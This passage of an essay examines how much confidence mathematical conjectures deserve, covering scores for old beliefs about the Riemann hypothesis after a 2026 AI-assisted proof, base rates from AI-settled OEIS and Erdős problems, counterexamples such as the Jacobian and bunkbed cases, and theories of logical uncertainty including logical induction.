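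The narrow margin was more informative about how a proof would have to work. When analysis can confine a function's zeros to a line, the zeros are usually evenly spaced, and evenly spaced zeros stay on the line after a small disturbance. Farmer concludes that the deep facts in any proof would come from number theory. Tao's first impression of Alpöge's proof fits this conclusion. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, the proof draws on arithmetic geometry and much of the Langlands program, a body of work connecting number theory with symmetry.

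None of these arguments gave a strong reason to expect the hypothesis to be false. Farmer did not infer from this that it was true, and he invited someone to write a companion paper on why there were no good reasons to believe it. The finite-field theorems would have been the hardest evidence to dismiss in such a paper. Together with the computations and the random-matrix match, they made a credence of around 0.9 reasonable, though nobody could have derived that number. A credence of 0.999 would have required more confidence about very large heights than this evidence justified.

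### Masullo's manuscript

A few people had another reason for confidence in 2026, because they had seen a draft proof. Alessandro Masullo, a mathematician at Stanford, had written a 940-page manuscript on the generalized Riemann hypothesis without using AI, and the number theorist Brian Conrad had been reading it for months. A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, put the draft online. Vakil (2026) wrote in *Hurried Announcement* that the draft was "so far looking good" and that the plan had been to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to polish it.

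Masullo began the work twelve years ago, and the draft covers a wider range of functions than Alpöge's proof, according to 大皖新闻's *AI六周，人类十二年* (2026). Masullo and Conrad already knew of scattered gaps in the draft when Vakil released it.

About eight hours later, Torres reports, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in the argument. Vakil said these would have to be resolved before anyone could accept the proof (IANS, 2026). Conrad told Scientific American that the manuscript was "undergoing major revision", as quoted in Number 10's *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that mathematicians were still working through the manuscript on 24 November. It is therefore only a proposed second proof, with reported problems.

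Many number theorists were cautious from the start because an earlier proof by Masullo had failed, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. Errors in the draft would not cast doubt on the hypothesis, which Alpöge's proof establishes separately. A corrected draft could still be valuable as an explanation. Landymore (2026) puts Alpöge's unpublished written version at 60,000 pages in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

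### Scoring the old beliefs

Since the hypothesis is true, anyone who recorded a credence in it before the proof now has a logarithmic score. The table gives the scores as losses, without their minus signs.

| Credence in the hypothesis | Loss, given that it is true | Loss if it had been false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.11 |

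The most confident believers scored best, but their extra confidence gained them little. Reporting 0.99 instead of 0.9 improved a score by about 0.1 if the hypothesis was true and worsened it by 2.3 if it was false. This was worthwhile only for someone who really thought the hypothesis had more than a 96 per cent chance of being true.

A credence can score well on one conjecture without being justified. Mertens would have scored well on the Riemann hypothesis, but he believed it because he trusted a conjecture that is false. Littlewood's warning about numerical evidence was sound, although he would have scored badly.

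One outcome also cannot show who was well calibrated. Suppose that 99 per cent of the claims to which a well-calibrated mathematician gives a credence of 0.99 are true, but only 90 per cent of those to which an overconfident colleague gives the same credence. If a mathematician gave the Riemann hypothesis a credence of 0.99, its truth favours the view that they are well calibrated over the view that they are overconfident by a factor of only 1.1. If the overconfident colleague's claims were independent, the chance of all of them being true would fall below 1 per cent only once there were 44 of them.

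Related conjectures are not fully separate tests of a person's confidence. The generalized Riemann hypothesis implies the ordinary one, which implies the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, so someone who was confident of all three was right about them mostly for the same reason.

People who judged well whether the hypothesis was true could still be wrong about when it would be proved. Williams reports that its truth surprised nobody, but many people had expected AI to take longer to prove it. Tao had suggested 2050 as a possible date for an AI-assisted proof. The Forecasting Research Institute had asked superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, whether anyone would solve another of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar Millennium problems by the end of 2026. They gave it a 10 per cent chance, which resulted in a loss of 2.30.

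## How often well-supported conjectures turn out false

Mathematicians can check Goldbach's conjecture in order from the smallest even number, and the Riemann hypothesis from the lowest zero. Many conjectures about polynomials, networks or arrangements of points have no such order. A counterexample to one of these may be a single peculiar construction among more candidates than any computer could list, and a search covers only a tiny and unusually simple part of them.

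An old conjecture of Euler's about whole numbers already had some of this character. In 1769 he conjectured that, for n above 2, it always takes at least n positive nth powers to add up to an nth power. Three cubes can make a cube, for example (3³ + 4³ + 5³ = 6³), but two cannot. The conjecture stood until 1966, when L. J. Lander and T. R. Parkin found by computer that

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

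A computer of the 1960s could try all of the about 18 million ways to choose four numbers below 144, which is too many to try by hand. The smallest counterexample for fourth powers is 95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴. Trying every set of three numbers up to 422,481 would take about 10¹⁶ attempts. Noam Elkies used the theory of elliptic curves to narrow the search and found the first counterexample for fourth powers, which was larger than this one.

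A rough random model gave some reason to doubt Euler's conjecture. The number of ways to choose four numbers up to N grows like N⁴, and the chance that a number of size N⁵ is a fifth power shrinks like 1/N⁴. Each doubling of N therefore adds about the same expected number of solutions, so the expected total grows without limit, like log N. But the model is unreliable, because it also predicts that two cubes sometimes add up to a cube, which never happens.

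### The Jacobian conjecture

Ott-Heinrich Keller posed the Jacobian conjecture in 1939. It concerns maps that move each point of a space to a new point by polynomial formulas. One such map in two dimensions sends (x, y) to (x + y², y), and the map that sends (x, y) to (x − y², y) undoes it. The Jacobian is a determinant of partial derivatives that measures how a map stretches space near each point. Where it is not zero, the map is invertible nearby, so points close together never land on the same spot. The conjecture is that if the Jacobian is the same nonzero constant everywhere, the map is invertible as a whole, and its inverse is also a polynomial map. (The coordinates can be complex numbers.)

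In one dimension this is easy, because a polynomial with a constant slope is a straight line. In 1980 Stuart Wang proved the conjecture for polynomials of degree 2 in any number of dimensions, and in 1983 T. T. Moh proved it for two-dimensional maps of degree up to 100. Opinion was still divided in 1997, when the specialist Arno van den Essen titled a survey of it *To believe or not to believe*.

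On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions, which he had found with Claude Fable. If u stands for 1 + xy, the map sends (x, y, z) to the point with coordinates

u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy)
y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian is −2 everywhere, yet it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), as Tao (2026) points out in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*. Anyone can confirm this with a little arithmetic. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) also checked the map in Isabelle, a proof checker similar to Lean.

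It is hard to say how many mathematicians had expected this. In *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, Cook (2026) describes asking Claude the question a couple of days after the announcement and being told that nobody had found a counterexample.

Tao explains why a brute-force search would have been unlikely to find the map. Its three polynomials have degree 7, so the Jacobian could have had degree 18. A polynomial of that degree in three variables has 1,329 coefficients besides the constant term, and all of them must be zero, but the map has only 360 coefficients to adjust. Even limiting those to −1, 0 and 1 would leave about 10¹⁷² maps to try, and the search would miss this one because one of its coefficients is 12.

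The map looks less miraculous once one knows that it comes from multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A cubic with three different roots splits into such a pair in three ways, since any of the roots can belong to the linear factor. Multiplication is therefore three-to-one, once the freedom to rescale the factors is removed. It is still locally invertible wherever the linear factor's root differs from the quadratic's, because after a small change to the cubic it remains clear which root belongs to which factor. Tao then restricts this map to a three-dimensional slice, chosen so that a polynomial change of variables turns the slice into ordinary three-dimensional space. He admits that he has no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for this.

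The earlier positive results covered infinitely many maps, but only simple ones. In 1982 Hyman Bass, Edwin Connell and David Wright showed that if the conjecture fails, it fails for some map of degree 3, though perhaps in many more dimensions. Wang's theorem had proved the conjecture for degree 2, so the lowest degree at which it fails is 3. In two dimensions the conjecture is still open.

### The unit distance conjecture

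No single arrangement of points could refute Erdős's unit distance conjecture. In 1946 he asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly 1 apart. A carefully scaled square grid gives many such pairs. For example, 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², so if the unit distance is √65 grid steps, each point away from the edges is at distance 1 from 16 others, compared with four if the unit is one step. Numbers with more prime factors of the right kind give even more pairs. The number of pairs produced by this method grows like n^(1 + c/log log n), where c is a constant.

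Erdős conjectured that nothing does much better than the grid, meaning that the exponent must tend to 1 as n grows. Mathematicians had proved only that it cannot stay above 4/3. According to the OpenAI announcement quoted in Hacker News' *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry*, most people had believed for decades that the grid was essentially the best possible. Their evidence was that nobody had found anything much better in 80 years.

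It was announced on 20 May 2026 that an internal OpenAI model had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, the model constructed arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) traces the construction to algebraic number theory. The construction uses number fields, which extend the ordinary fractions, and an argument named after Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich, whose 1964 theorem shows that infinite towers of such fields exist.

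Drawing points on a computer would never have revealed this, because the grid's exponent falls so slowly. With the usual large-n estimate of c = log 2, a grid would still beat n^(1 + δ) until n had about 455,000 digits if δ were 0.05, or about 5 × 10²⁹ digits if δ were 0.01. The failure to beat the grid was therefore weak evidence that no arrangement could, though it was good evidence that known methods could not.

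### The bunkbed conjecture

The bunkbed conjecture, which Pieter Kasteleyn proposed in 1985, seemed almost too obvious to test. It concerns two copies of a network, one above the other, with vertical posts joining some of the points to their copies. Each horizontal link is removed with probability 1/2, and all the posts stay. If u and v are two points on the lower level and v′ is the copy of v on the upper level, the conjecture is that u is at least as likely to remain connected to v as to v′, for any network and any placement of posts. The conjecture also covers every other probability of removal.

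The claim sounds right because reaching v′ requires a route up a post. Richthammer (2022), in *Bunkbed conjecture for complete bipartite graphs and related classes of graphs*, described it as believed for every finite network. Mathematicians had proved surprisingly few cases, including some very regular networks and networks with at most two posts. Olle Häggström's proof of the corresponding statement for random walks was also encouraging.

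Gladkov, Pak and Zimin (2024), in *The bunkbed conjecture is false*, first tried to refute the conjecture by computer. They tested all 12,113 connected networks with up to eight points and found no counterexample. They then adapted a machine-learning method that Adam Zsolt Wagner had used to disprove five open conjectures in graph theory. A neural network generated networks with 20 or 30 points and three to five posts. A program estimated the two probabilities for each network from 4,000 random trials, and the neural network adjusted its output to bring the probability of reaching v′ closer to exceeding that of reaching v.

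They ran this six times on a large computing cluster at UCLA. Each time the gap between the probabilities shrank to less than 0.01, close to the sampling error, but the probability for v stayed higher. Someone looking only at these runs would have become slightly more confident in the conjecture.

The refutation came from theory instead. *The bunkbed conjecture is not robust to generalisation* (Hollom, June 2024) had shown that several similar conjectures are false, including one for networks whose links each join three points. Hollom's counterexample to the three-point version has ten points and six triple links. Under a slightly different rule for removing links, u reaches v with probability 12/64 and v′ with probability 13/64. Gladkov and his colleagues replaced each triple link with a piece of ordinary network that behaves almost the same way. Each piece has 1,205 points, and the complete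 network has 7,222 points, 14,442 links and three posts. In this network u is more likely to be connected to v′ than to v, by less than one part in 10⁴³³¹.

A computer calculation shows that 82 points are enough, with a gap of about 10⁻⁴⁷. There are about 10⁸⁷⁷ different networks with 82 points. Even if the search had found the right one, it would have needed at least 10⁴⁷ random trials to detect the gap. Gladkov and colleagues later concluded that their search was "doomed to failure". In Bayes' rule, S was practically 1, so the six clean runs should not have changed anyone's credence.

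Hollom's paper was much better evidence about the bunkbed conjecture. His results surprised him because the intuition behind the original conjecture supports the versions he disproved equally well. Pólya's rule is that confidence in a conjecture can only fall when a possible reason for believing it is discredited. By that rule, confidence in the bunkbed conjecture should have fallen in June 2024, four months before it was refuted.

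### Two beliefs about computation

In theoretical computer science, too, some conjectures that people had believed or disputed for years turned out true and others false. The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, is about puzzles with many variables, where each rule links two variables so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. If some solution satisfies every rule, finding it is easy, because one can guess a single value and follow the consequences. Khot conjectured that the problem becomes much harder when a few rules may fail. If each variable has enough possible values, he proposed, it is NP-hard to tell a puzzle in which 99 per cent of the rules can hold together from one in which only 1 per cent can. NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check. He conjectured the same for percentages arbitrarily close to 100 and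 0.

Experts had good reasons to disagree about this conjecture. In 2010 Sanjeev Arora, Boaz Barak and David Steurer found an algorithm for these puzzles that was much faster than people expect for a typical NP-hard problem. In 2018 Khot, Dor Minzer and Muli Safra finished proving a weaker version, with half of the rules instead of 99 per cent, which made many people more inclined to believe the full conjecture. Scott Aaronson's post "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026) reports that OpenAI released an AI proof of the full conjecture on 6 October, with a version in Lean.

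The same release overturned a conjecture about how fast two n-digit numbers can be multiplied. The school method takes about n² steps. In 1960 Andrey Kolmogorov conjectured that no method could do substantially better, but within about a week his student Anatoly Karatsuba found one that takes about n^1.585 steps. In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen conjectured that the true limit is n log n, and in 2019 David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven found a method that reaches it. Most people thought no method could be faster, but the AI's algorithm needs very slightly fewer steps than n log n.

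Nobody had proved that n log n was necessary. People believed it because nobody had found anything faster, and the belief about unit distances rested on a similar failure to find anything better. Kolmogorov's conjecture had rested on the same kind of evidence, gathered over a much longer period.

Polls are of limited help in judging such beliefs. William Gasarch has asked complexity theorists three times whether P equals NP, that is, whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. The share who answered no rose from 61 per cent in 2002 to 83 per cent in 2012 and 88 per cent in 2019. Nobody can check these answers yet because the question is still open. The percentages also don't measure how confident the respondents were. If every respondent thought P ≠ NP had a probability of 0.6, all of them would answer no, and the poll would report 100 per cent.

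### Counting proofs and refutations

Famous refutations are weak evidence of how often conjectures fail, because people remember them for being surprising. Estimating a base rate requires a set of conjectures chosen before anyone knew whether they were true.

Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, used Google's Gemini to select about 500 open conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), leaving out famous ones, and translate them into Lean. Their system settled 44 of the resulting 492 in May 2026. In August, Adamczewski (2026), in *OEIS Open*, tried newer models on the same 492, and the best model settled 147, costing up to $50 per attempt. A model could succeed by proving either the conjecture or its negation.

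In a sample of 80 entries from Adamczewski's list of the costliest solutions, 60 are proofs and 20 are refutations. One refutation does not count because two sequences were mixed up in the Lean version of Antti Karttunen's conjecture, as he pointed out in the discussion under Adamczewski's *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures* (2026). That leaves 19 refutations out of 79, or 24 per cent.

An older batch from the same database turned out very differently. *Prove or Disprove* (Stephan, 2004) listed about a hundred conjectures that Stephan had found by scanning the OEIS for patterns and kept because they surprised him. In a sample of nearly 80 outcomes from the next year or so, only one was a refutation, and that conjecture first failed at 48,862.

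The difference probably comes from the kind of claim. Stephan's conjectures were mostly exact formulas for sequences, and a wrong formula rarely matches a long list of terms by accident. Adamczewski's sample shows a similar contrast. Only one of its 17 conjectures by Peter Bala, which were mostly about divisibility, was false. Zhi-Wei Sun proposed 37 per cent of the whole batch, and six of Sun's conjectures were refuted while fewer than six were proved. Many of them resemble Goldbach's, stating that every number beyond some point has a certain kind of representation or that a short list of exceptions is complete.

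A computer can refute a claim of this kind by finding one more exception, but proving it may be as hard as proving Goldbach's conjecture. False claims are therefore much more likely to be settled than true ones. Sun's six refuted conjectures make up most of those settled in the sample, but only about 3 per cent of the roughly 182 that Sun contributed to the batch.

This effect makes the overall base rate very uncertain. If 24 per cent of all 147 settled conjectures are false, that is about 35. The other 345 are unsettled. The share of false conjectures in the batch could be from 7 per cent, if all the unsettled ones are true, to 77 per cent, if all are false.

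The Erdős problems are even harder to count. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran their system on formal statements of 353 of them and settled nine. Whether a result is a proof or a refutation can depend on how the problem is interpreted. In problem 741, which concerns how densely sums of numbers from a set are spread, the system disproved the claim under one definition of density and proved it under another, and a third version is still open. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) selected 68 of the hardest and most interesting of the 652 problems open in August. GPT-6 Astra settled 3 per cent of the 68, and four other models settled none.

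With most announcements, nobody outside the company knows how many problems the AI tried. Adamczewski and Bloom call the announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". When OpenAI published ten major results on 1 August, its researcher Noam Brown said the company had tried other major problems without success, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. A rough count of attempts is available for OpenAI's October release. Mowshowitz's "New Math from OpenAI" (October 2026) reports that the model tried about 4,000 problems and that the manuscripts contained solutions or progress on 372. The 372 include partial answers, so they don't measure how often conjectures are true.

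### From a base rate to a prior

The OEIS refutations also give some evidence about the late-failure probability S(N). In 13 of them, the counterexample is a single number. Six are below a million, four are between a million and a trillion, and three are above a trillion, the largest about 2.9 × 10¹⁹. This spread over many orders of magnitude fits the logarithmic assumption much better than a constant failure rate.

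One of the 13 shows how a conjecture can pass every small case. It concerns the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(n − 2), written in lowest terms, and the difference between its numerator and denominator. For n = 7 the sum is 137/60, and the difference is 77, which is a multiple of 7. For n = 6 the sum is 25/12, and the difference is 13, which is not a multiple of 6. In 2019 Amiram Eldar and Thomas Ordowski conjectured that, for n above 2, the difference is a multiple of n exactly when n is prime. This fails at n = 283,686,649, which is 16,843². The prime 16,843 is the smallest Wolstenholme prime, and only one other is known. Baker valued tiny numbers because they include most of the unusual cases, but no tiny number is a Wolstenholme prime.

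Suppose that a new conjecture of the same general kind appears in the OEIS, and that we know nothing else about it. Taking the base rate as the prior gives p of about 3/4. Seven of the 13 counterexamples are above a million, so S(10⁶) is about 0.54. After a clean search up to a million, the posterior is

0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.54) = 0.85

After a clean search up to a trillion, S is 3/13 and the posterior is 0.93. If the conjecture were an exact formula like Stephan's, the prior would be nearer 0.99, and neither search would raise that probability much.

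These figures are rough. The 13 exclude counterexamples too large for the models to find, so the true S is probably higher and the posteriors lower. But some of the conjectures may have smaller counterexamples that the models did not report. The choice of batch matters most, because a conjecture belongs to many groups at once, by author, subject and form, and each has its own base rate. There is no good group for a famous problem such as Goldbach's, because the batches leave out famous problems and few other problems have received as much attention.

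### Whether to try harder to disprove

Igor Pak, one of the three people who refuted the bunkbed conjecture, thinks mathematicians put too little effort into looking for counterexamples. He had argued this in a 2020 essay, "What if they are all wrong?" IFLScience quotes his explanation of why the conjecture lasted so long: "Why look for a counterexample if the conjecture is so obviously true?"

The formula for the posterior supports him. When everybody tries to prove a conjecture, nobody is likely to refute it even if it is false, so S is close to 1 and the conjecture's survival for 40 years is only weak evidence that it is true. Belief can then sustain itself, because people who are sure of a conjecture don't look for evidence against it.

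One can reply that looking for counterexamples is often a waste of time. Pak's own computer search could not have succeeded, and the eventual refutation depended on years of work on special cases and generalisations by people who mostly hoped for a proof. A failed proof attempt can show where a counterexample would have to be, which is more than mathematicians usually learn from a failed random search. Dividing effort equally between proof and disproof would also be inefficient for conjectures like Stephan's, nearly all of which are true.

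The reply is strongest against blind searches and weaker against constructions like the one Gladkov and his colleagues built, which require as much theory as a proof. Someone who thinks a conjecture is 90 per cent likely to be true might still reasonably spend a good part of their time trying to disprove it, if a refutation would be much easier to find than a proof.

AI has also made it much easier to look for counterexamples. Zucker's *You Should Do a Breakthrough* describes how Matty Hempstead, a computer science graduate with no interest in graph theory, gave ChatGPT 5.6 Pro a link to a list of open conjectures and told it to pick one and find a counterexample. The model refuted a conjecture that had been open for about 22 years.

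## How a statement that logic already settles can have a probability

Under the standard axioms of probability, a credence of 0.9 in Goldbach's conjecture is a mistake unless the conjecture is true but unprovable. If ordinary arithmetic proves it, the credence has to be 1. If it is false, a finite calculation can show that some even number is a counterexample, so the credence has to be 0. The late-failure probability S(N) has the same problem, because a finite calculation also determines whether an exception exists below 4 × 10¹⁸. A reasoner who fully obeyed the axioms would learn nothing from that search, because they would already know its result.

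### One digit of π

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difficulty with the 87,653rd decimal digit of π. Probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1, and if A implies B, it makes B at least as probable as A. Suppose the digit is a 7. The rules of arithmetic imply that it is, so anyone certain of those rules must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Philosophers call this demand logical omniscience. Someone who has not calculated the digit and gives each of the ten possibilities a credence of 0.1 seems sensible but does not meet the demand.

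Finding out how a hidden coin landed requires a new observation, but calculation alone is enough to find the digit. The axioms of probability allow for ignorance about the coin but not about the digit.

The usual defence of the axioms is that anyone who breaks them will accept bets that are certain to lose. Suppose someone sells ten tickets at 10p each, one for each possible digit, and the right ticket pays £1. An opponent who has calculated the digit buys only that ticket and is sure to make 90p. The philosopher Ellery Eells pointed out in 1990 that the opponent needs only one logical fact that the seller lacks. By this standard, only a logically omniscient person is safe from bets that are certain to lose.

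### Four ways to relax the demand

In 1967 Ian Hacking proposed that the probability axioms should apply only to what a person has worked out. A person may know A, and know that A implies B, without having inferred B. On his view, something is possible for a person who does not yet know it to be false, so before the calculation all ten digits are possible and a credence of 0.1 in each breaks no rule. But a credence of 0.9 in a 7 would be just as acceptable before the calculation, provided the other nine credences added up to 0.1. Garrabrant and colleagues make this objection to any proposal that ignores an implication until somebody has proved it.

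The statistician I. J. Good, who later conjectured how widely the Mertens function oscillates, had recognised the problem by 1950. He later called probabilities that change through thought alone "dynamic". For example, a chess program's estimate of White's chances changes as the program looks further ahead, although the position stays the same. Similarly, the probability that the digit is a 7 is 0.1 before the calculation and 0 or 1 after it. Good gave up the principle that only new evidence should change a probability. Bayes' rule does not determine how much a probability should change through thought alone, and he offered no general rule that does.

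In 1983 Daniel Garber proposed a way to keep Bayes' rule by treating logical relations as things a reasoner can learn. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory allows. What Einstein learned in 1915 was that general relativity implies the right shift. Garber added sentences such as "general relativity implies this shift" to the reasoner's language as units with no inner structure, so that a reasoner could be unsure of them. Suppose someone gives the theory a credence of 0.3, and thinks the implication has a 0.8 chance of holding if the theory is true and 0.4 if it is false. Learning that it holds raises their credence in the theory to 0.24/(0.24 + 0.28), or about 0.46.

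Garber's reasoner must still recognize everything that follows from the meanings of "and", "or" and "not". This is a heavy demand, because deciding whether a long combination of sentences joined by these words can be true is NP-hard. "Implies" also loses most of its meaning, because Garber required only that someone certain of a theory, and certain that it implies a result, be certain of the result too.

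Haim Gaifman suggested in 2004 that a reasoner's credences need to be coherent only within a limited set of sentences, counting only deductions that stay inside the set. If the set contains the ten statements about the digit but none of the steps of the long calculation, a credence of 0.1 in each statement is coherent. Adding those steps can force the credences to change. Gaifman therefore gave up the idea that each statement has a single probability, because the credence depends on which other sentences are chosen for the reasoner to consider.

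### Prices that nobody can exploit

Garrabrant and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute kept the idea of betting but limited the opponents. They imagine a market where a share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 90 cents represents a credence of 0.9. Each day a slow theorem-prover publishes more results. On day n, for instance, it might publish every theorem with a proof of at most n characters.

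The traders are computer programs. On day n, a trader uses the prices so far to decide what to buy and sell, and its running time may grow no faster than a fixed power of n (polynomial time). Its shares are valued under every assignment of "true" and "false" to sentences that does not contradict the results published so far. A trader exploits the market if, across all these valuations, its losses stay within a fixed limit but its gains grow without limit. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no polynomial-time trader can exploit it.

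A trader can find a mistake in the prices without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose arithmetic proves "A or B" but neither A nor B. If A costs 20 cents and B costs 30, a trader can buy one share of each for 50 cents, and the pair is worth at least a dollar once the theorem-prover has proved "A or B". A trader who could keep buying at those prices would exploit the market, so the two prices must eventually add up to about a dollar or more.

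Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can produce such prices. The program lists every possible trader, gives each a budget, and combines them into one large trader, with smaller weights for traders further down the list. On day n, it searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, however the sentences turn out. The combined trader's total gain therefore never exceeds a dollar. If any single trader could gain without limit, the combined one would too, so none can.

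The search for prices succeeds only if a small change in a price causes only a small change in the orders. A sentence might amount to "my price today is below 50 cents", which is true if the price is 49 cents and false if it is 50. A trader who switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would leave the market with no stable price. If the trader's orders change gradually, there is a price at which the trader neither buys nor sells.

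### Random-looking digits and unrefuted claims

Anyone can compute the nth digit of π in polynomial time, so Garrabrant and colleagues consider digits at positions that grow far faster than any trader could reach. Suppose these digits look random to the traders, meaning that no rule they can compute picks out positions where 7 is more or less common than one in ten. The price of "this digit is a 7" then approaches 10 cents for later digits in the series. If it kept dropping to 8 cents, a trader could buy each time and make an average of 2 cents per share. When the theorem-prover reaches a particular digit, the price for that digit moves to $0 or $1. The theory therefore requires a reasoner who has not yet done the calculation to have a credence of 0.1, a requirement that Hacking's proposal could not explain.

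In such a market, the price of Goldbach's conjecture would go to 0 if the conjecture is false, because the theorem-prover would find a counterexample. The price would go to 1 if the conjecture is provable, and would settle strictly between 0 and 1 if it is true but unprovable.

The price of an unrefuted claim cannot fall to 0. If it kept falling toward 0, a trader could spend 50 cents on a share when the price dropped below 1/2, 25 cents on another when it dropped below 1/4, and so on, collecting an unlimited number of shares for a total of one dollar. A trader who sells in the same way keeps the price of an unprovable claim from rising to 1. The final price is also limited by how long a description the claim needs, and the price of a simple claim must stay further from 0.

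The market does better on individual cases. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, arithmetic proves each case of it, and for large n the market prices the nth case near $1 by day n, even if no single proof covers them all. Unlike Laplace's rule of succession, a logical inductor also gives a universal claim that is never refuted a positive probability in the limit.

In 1964 Gaifman had proposed a stronger requirement, that credence in a universal claim should approach 1 as the reasoner sees that all its instances hold. Garrabrant and colleagues note that no computable method can always meet this requirement and also end with consistent beliefs. The axioms of arithmetic also hold in number systems with extra, infinitely large members, and a true universal claim that the axioms cannot prove is false in some of these systems. Checking the claim for ordinary numbers cannot rule those systems out.

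The criterion doesn't determine a probability for Goldbach's conjecture today, because it concerns only the long run. Changing the prices on finitely many days doesn't affect whether a market satisfies it, so a market could price the conjecture at 0 for its first trillion days and still be a logical inductor. The search to 4 × 10¹⁸ is also finite, so the theory permits any credence at the end of it. No program can calculate how long it will take for the price of a provable sentence to come within a given distance of 1, because such a program could be used to decide which statements are provable, which is impossible. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

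### Whether a reason exists

Gowers suggests that credences of this kind are really about something other than the statement itself, and he starts with an easier case. He took five digits from the middle of 2¹²⁰⁰ and added them to 1,000,000. Because this procedure had no apparent connection with primality, he gave the result a 7 per cent chance of being prime, the usual rate near a million. The result, 1,006,441, is prime, but the 7 per cent described the class of numbers he could have picked in similar ways.

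Goldbach's conjecture does not obviously belong to such a class, so Gowers considers what would happen if it were false. Some huge even number would not be the sum of any two primes, even though the random model predicts an enormous number of such pairs. Gowers's no-coincidence principle is that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. His credence in the conjecture is a judgement that there is probably no such reason. The no-miracle principle extends this to surprises that have no natural probability. For example, it would be a miracle if being able to multiply large numbers quickly guaranteed being able to factor them quickly.

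For example, (1 + √2)³⁰, which is about 304 billion, is within 3.3 × 10⁻¹² of a whole number. This is because adding (1 − √2)³⁰, which is only 3.3 × 10⁻¹², gives exactly a whole number. When both powers are multiplied out and added, every term containing √2 cancels. A number with no special structure would come this close to a whole number about once in 150 billion times. If even one such expression in 10,000 has a special reason to be close, then a close one is about 15 million times more likely to have a reason than to be close by luck.

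Whether a reason exists is as fixed as whether the conjecture is true, so giving it a probability might seem to raise the original problem again. Gowers answers that the credence describes a class of possible miracles, only a small share of which have explanations. The credence is then a real frequency, but somebody still has to choose the class, and the OEIS conjectures show how much that choice can matter.

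His account also clarifies the meaning of S(N). Some patterns hold for a long time and then stop for explainable reasons, so a search that finds no counterexample leaves some doubt on its own. But very few imaginable explanations for a failure of Goldbach's conjecture would also let the number of ways to write an even number as a sum of two primes follow the random model closely throughout the checked range.

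A variation on a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman tests the account further. Suppose someone conjectures that no power of 2^1,000,000,000 is a sum of two primes, but that every other even number above 2 is. Every even number checked so far fits this conjecture and Goldbach's equally well. Yet nobody believes the new conjecture, and Gowers can explain why. It is false if the primes keep behaving as usual, whereas Goldbach's is false only if a miracle happens.

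The same test would have given people reason to doubt that π(x) always stays below li(x). The waves from the zeta zeros were bound to line up eventually, so π(x) could overtake li(x) without a miracle. The Jacobian conjecture is a harder case. Its counterexample looks like a miracle, and before July 2026 nobody knew of a reason for one to exist. The reason turned out to be the way cubic polynomials factor. The no-miracle principle still holds, but anyone who had taken the lack of a known reason as strong evidence that there was none would have been wrong.

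### Presuming independence

Gowers leaves the estimates to a mathematician's judgement. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) ask whether a computer could make them by a fixed rule. They start from the principle that if one knows the probabilities of A and B but nothing about how A and B are related, one should multiply the two to estimate the probability that both are true. Heuristic arguments such as Hardy and Littlewood's use this principle, and one can revise the estimate after finding a connection.

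Their example of a fixed mathematical statement with a middling probability is that no 256-bit input to SHA-256, a standard scrambling function in cryptography, produces an output of 256 zeros. If each output bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, independently of the rest, a given input has a 2⁻²⁵⁶ chance of producing all zeros. There are 2²⁵⁶ inputs, so the statement gets a credence of (1 − 2⁻²⁵⁶) raised to the power 2²⁵⁶, which is about 1/e, or 0.37. Checking a trillion trillion inputs without finding one that produces all zeros would change this only beyond the fiftieth decimal place.

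Such an estimate can be wrong by chance. Multiplying probabilities predicts about one pair of twin primes (primes that differ by 2) between 10,000 and 10,100, but there are four, beginning at 10,007, 10,037, 10,067 and 10,091. The estimate can also be wrong because the calculated probability doesn't account for a connection that nobody has noticed, like the divisibility by 2 that Cramér's model ignored.

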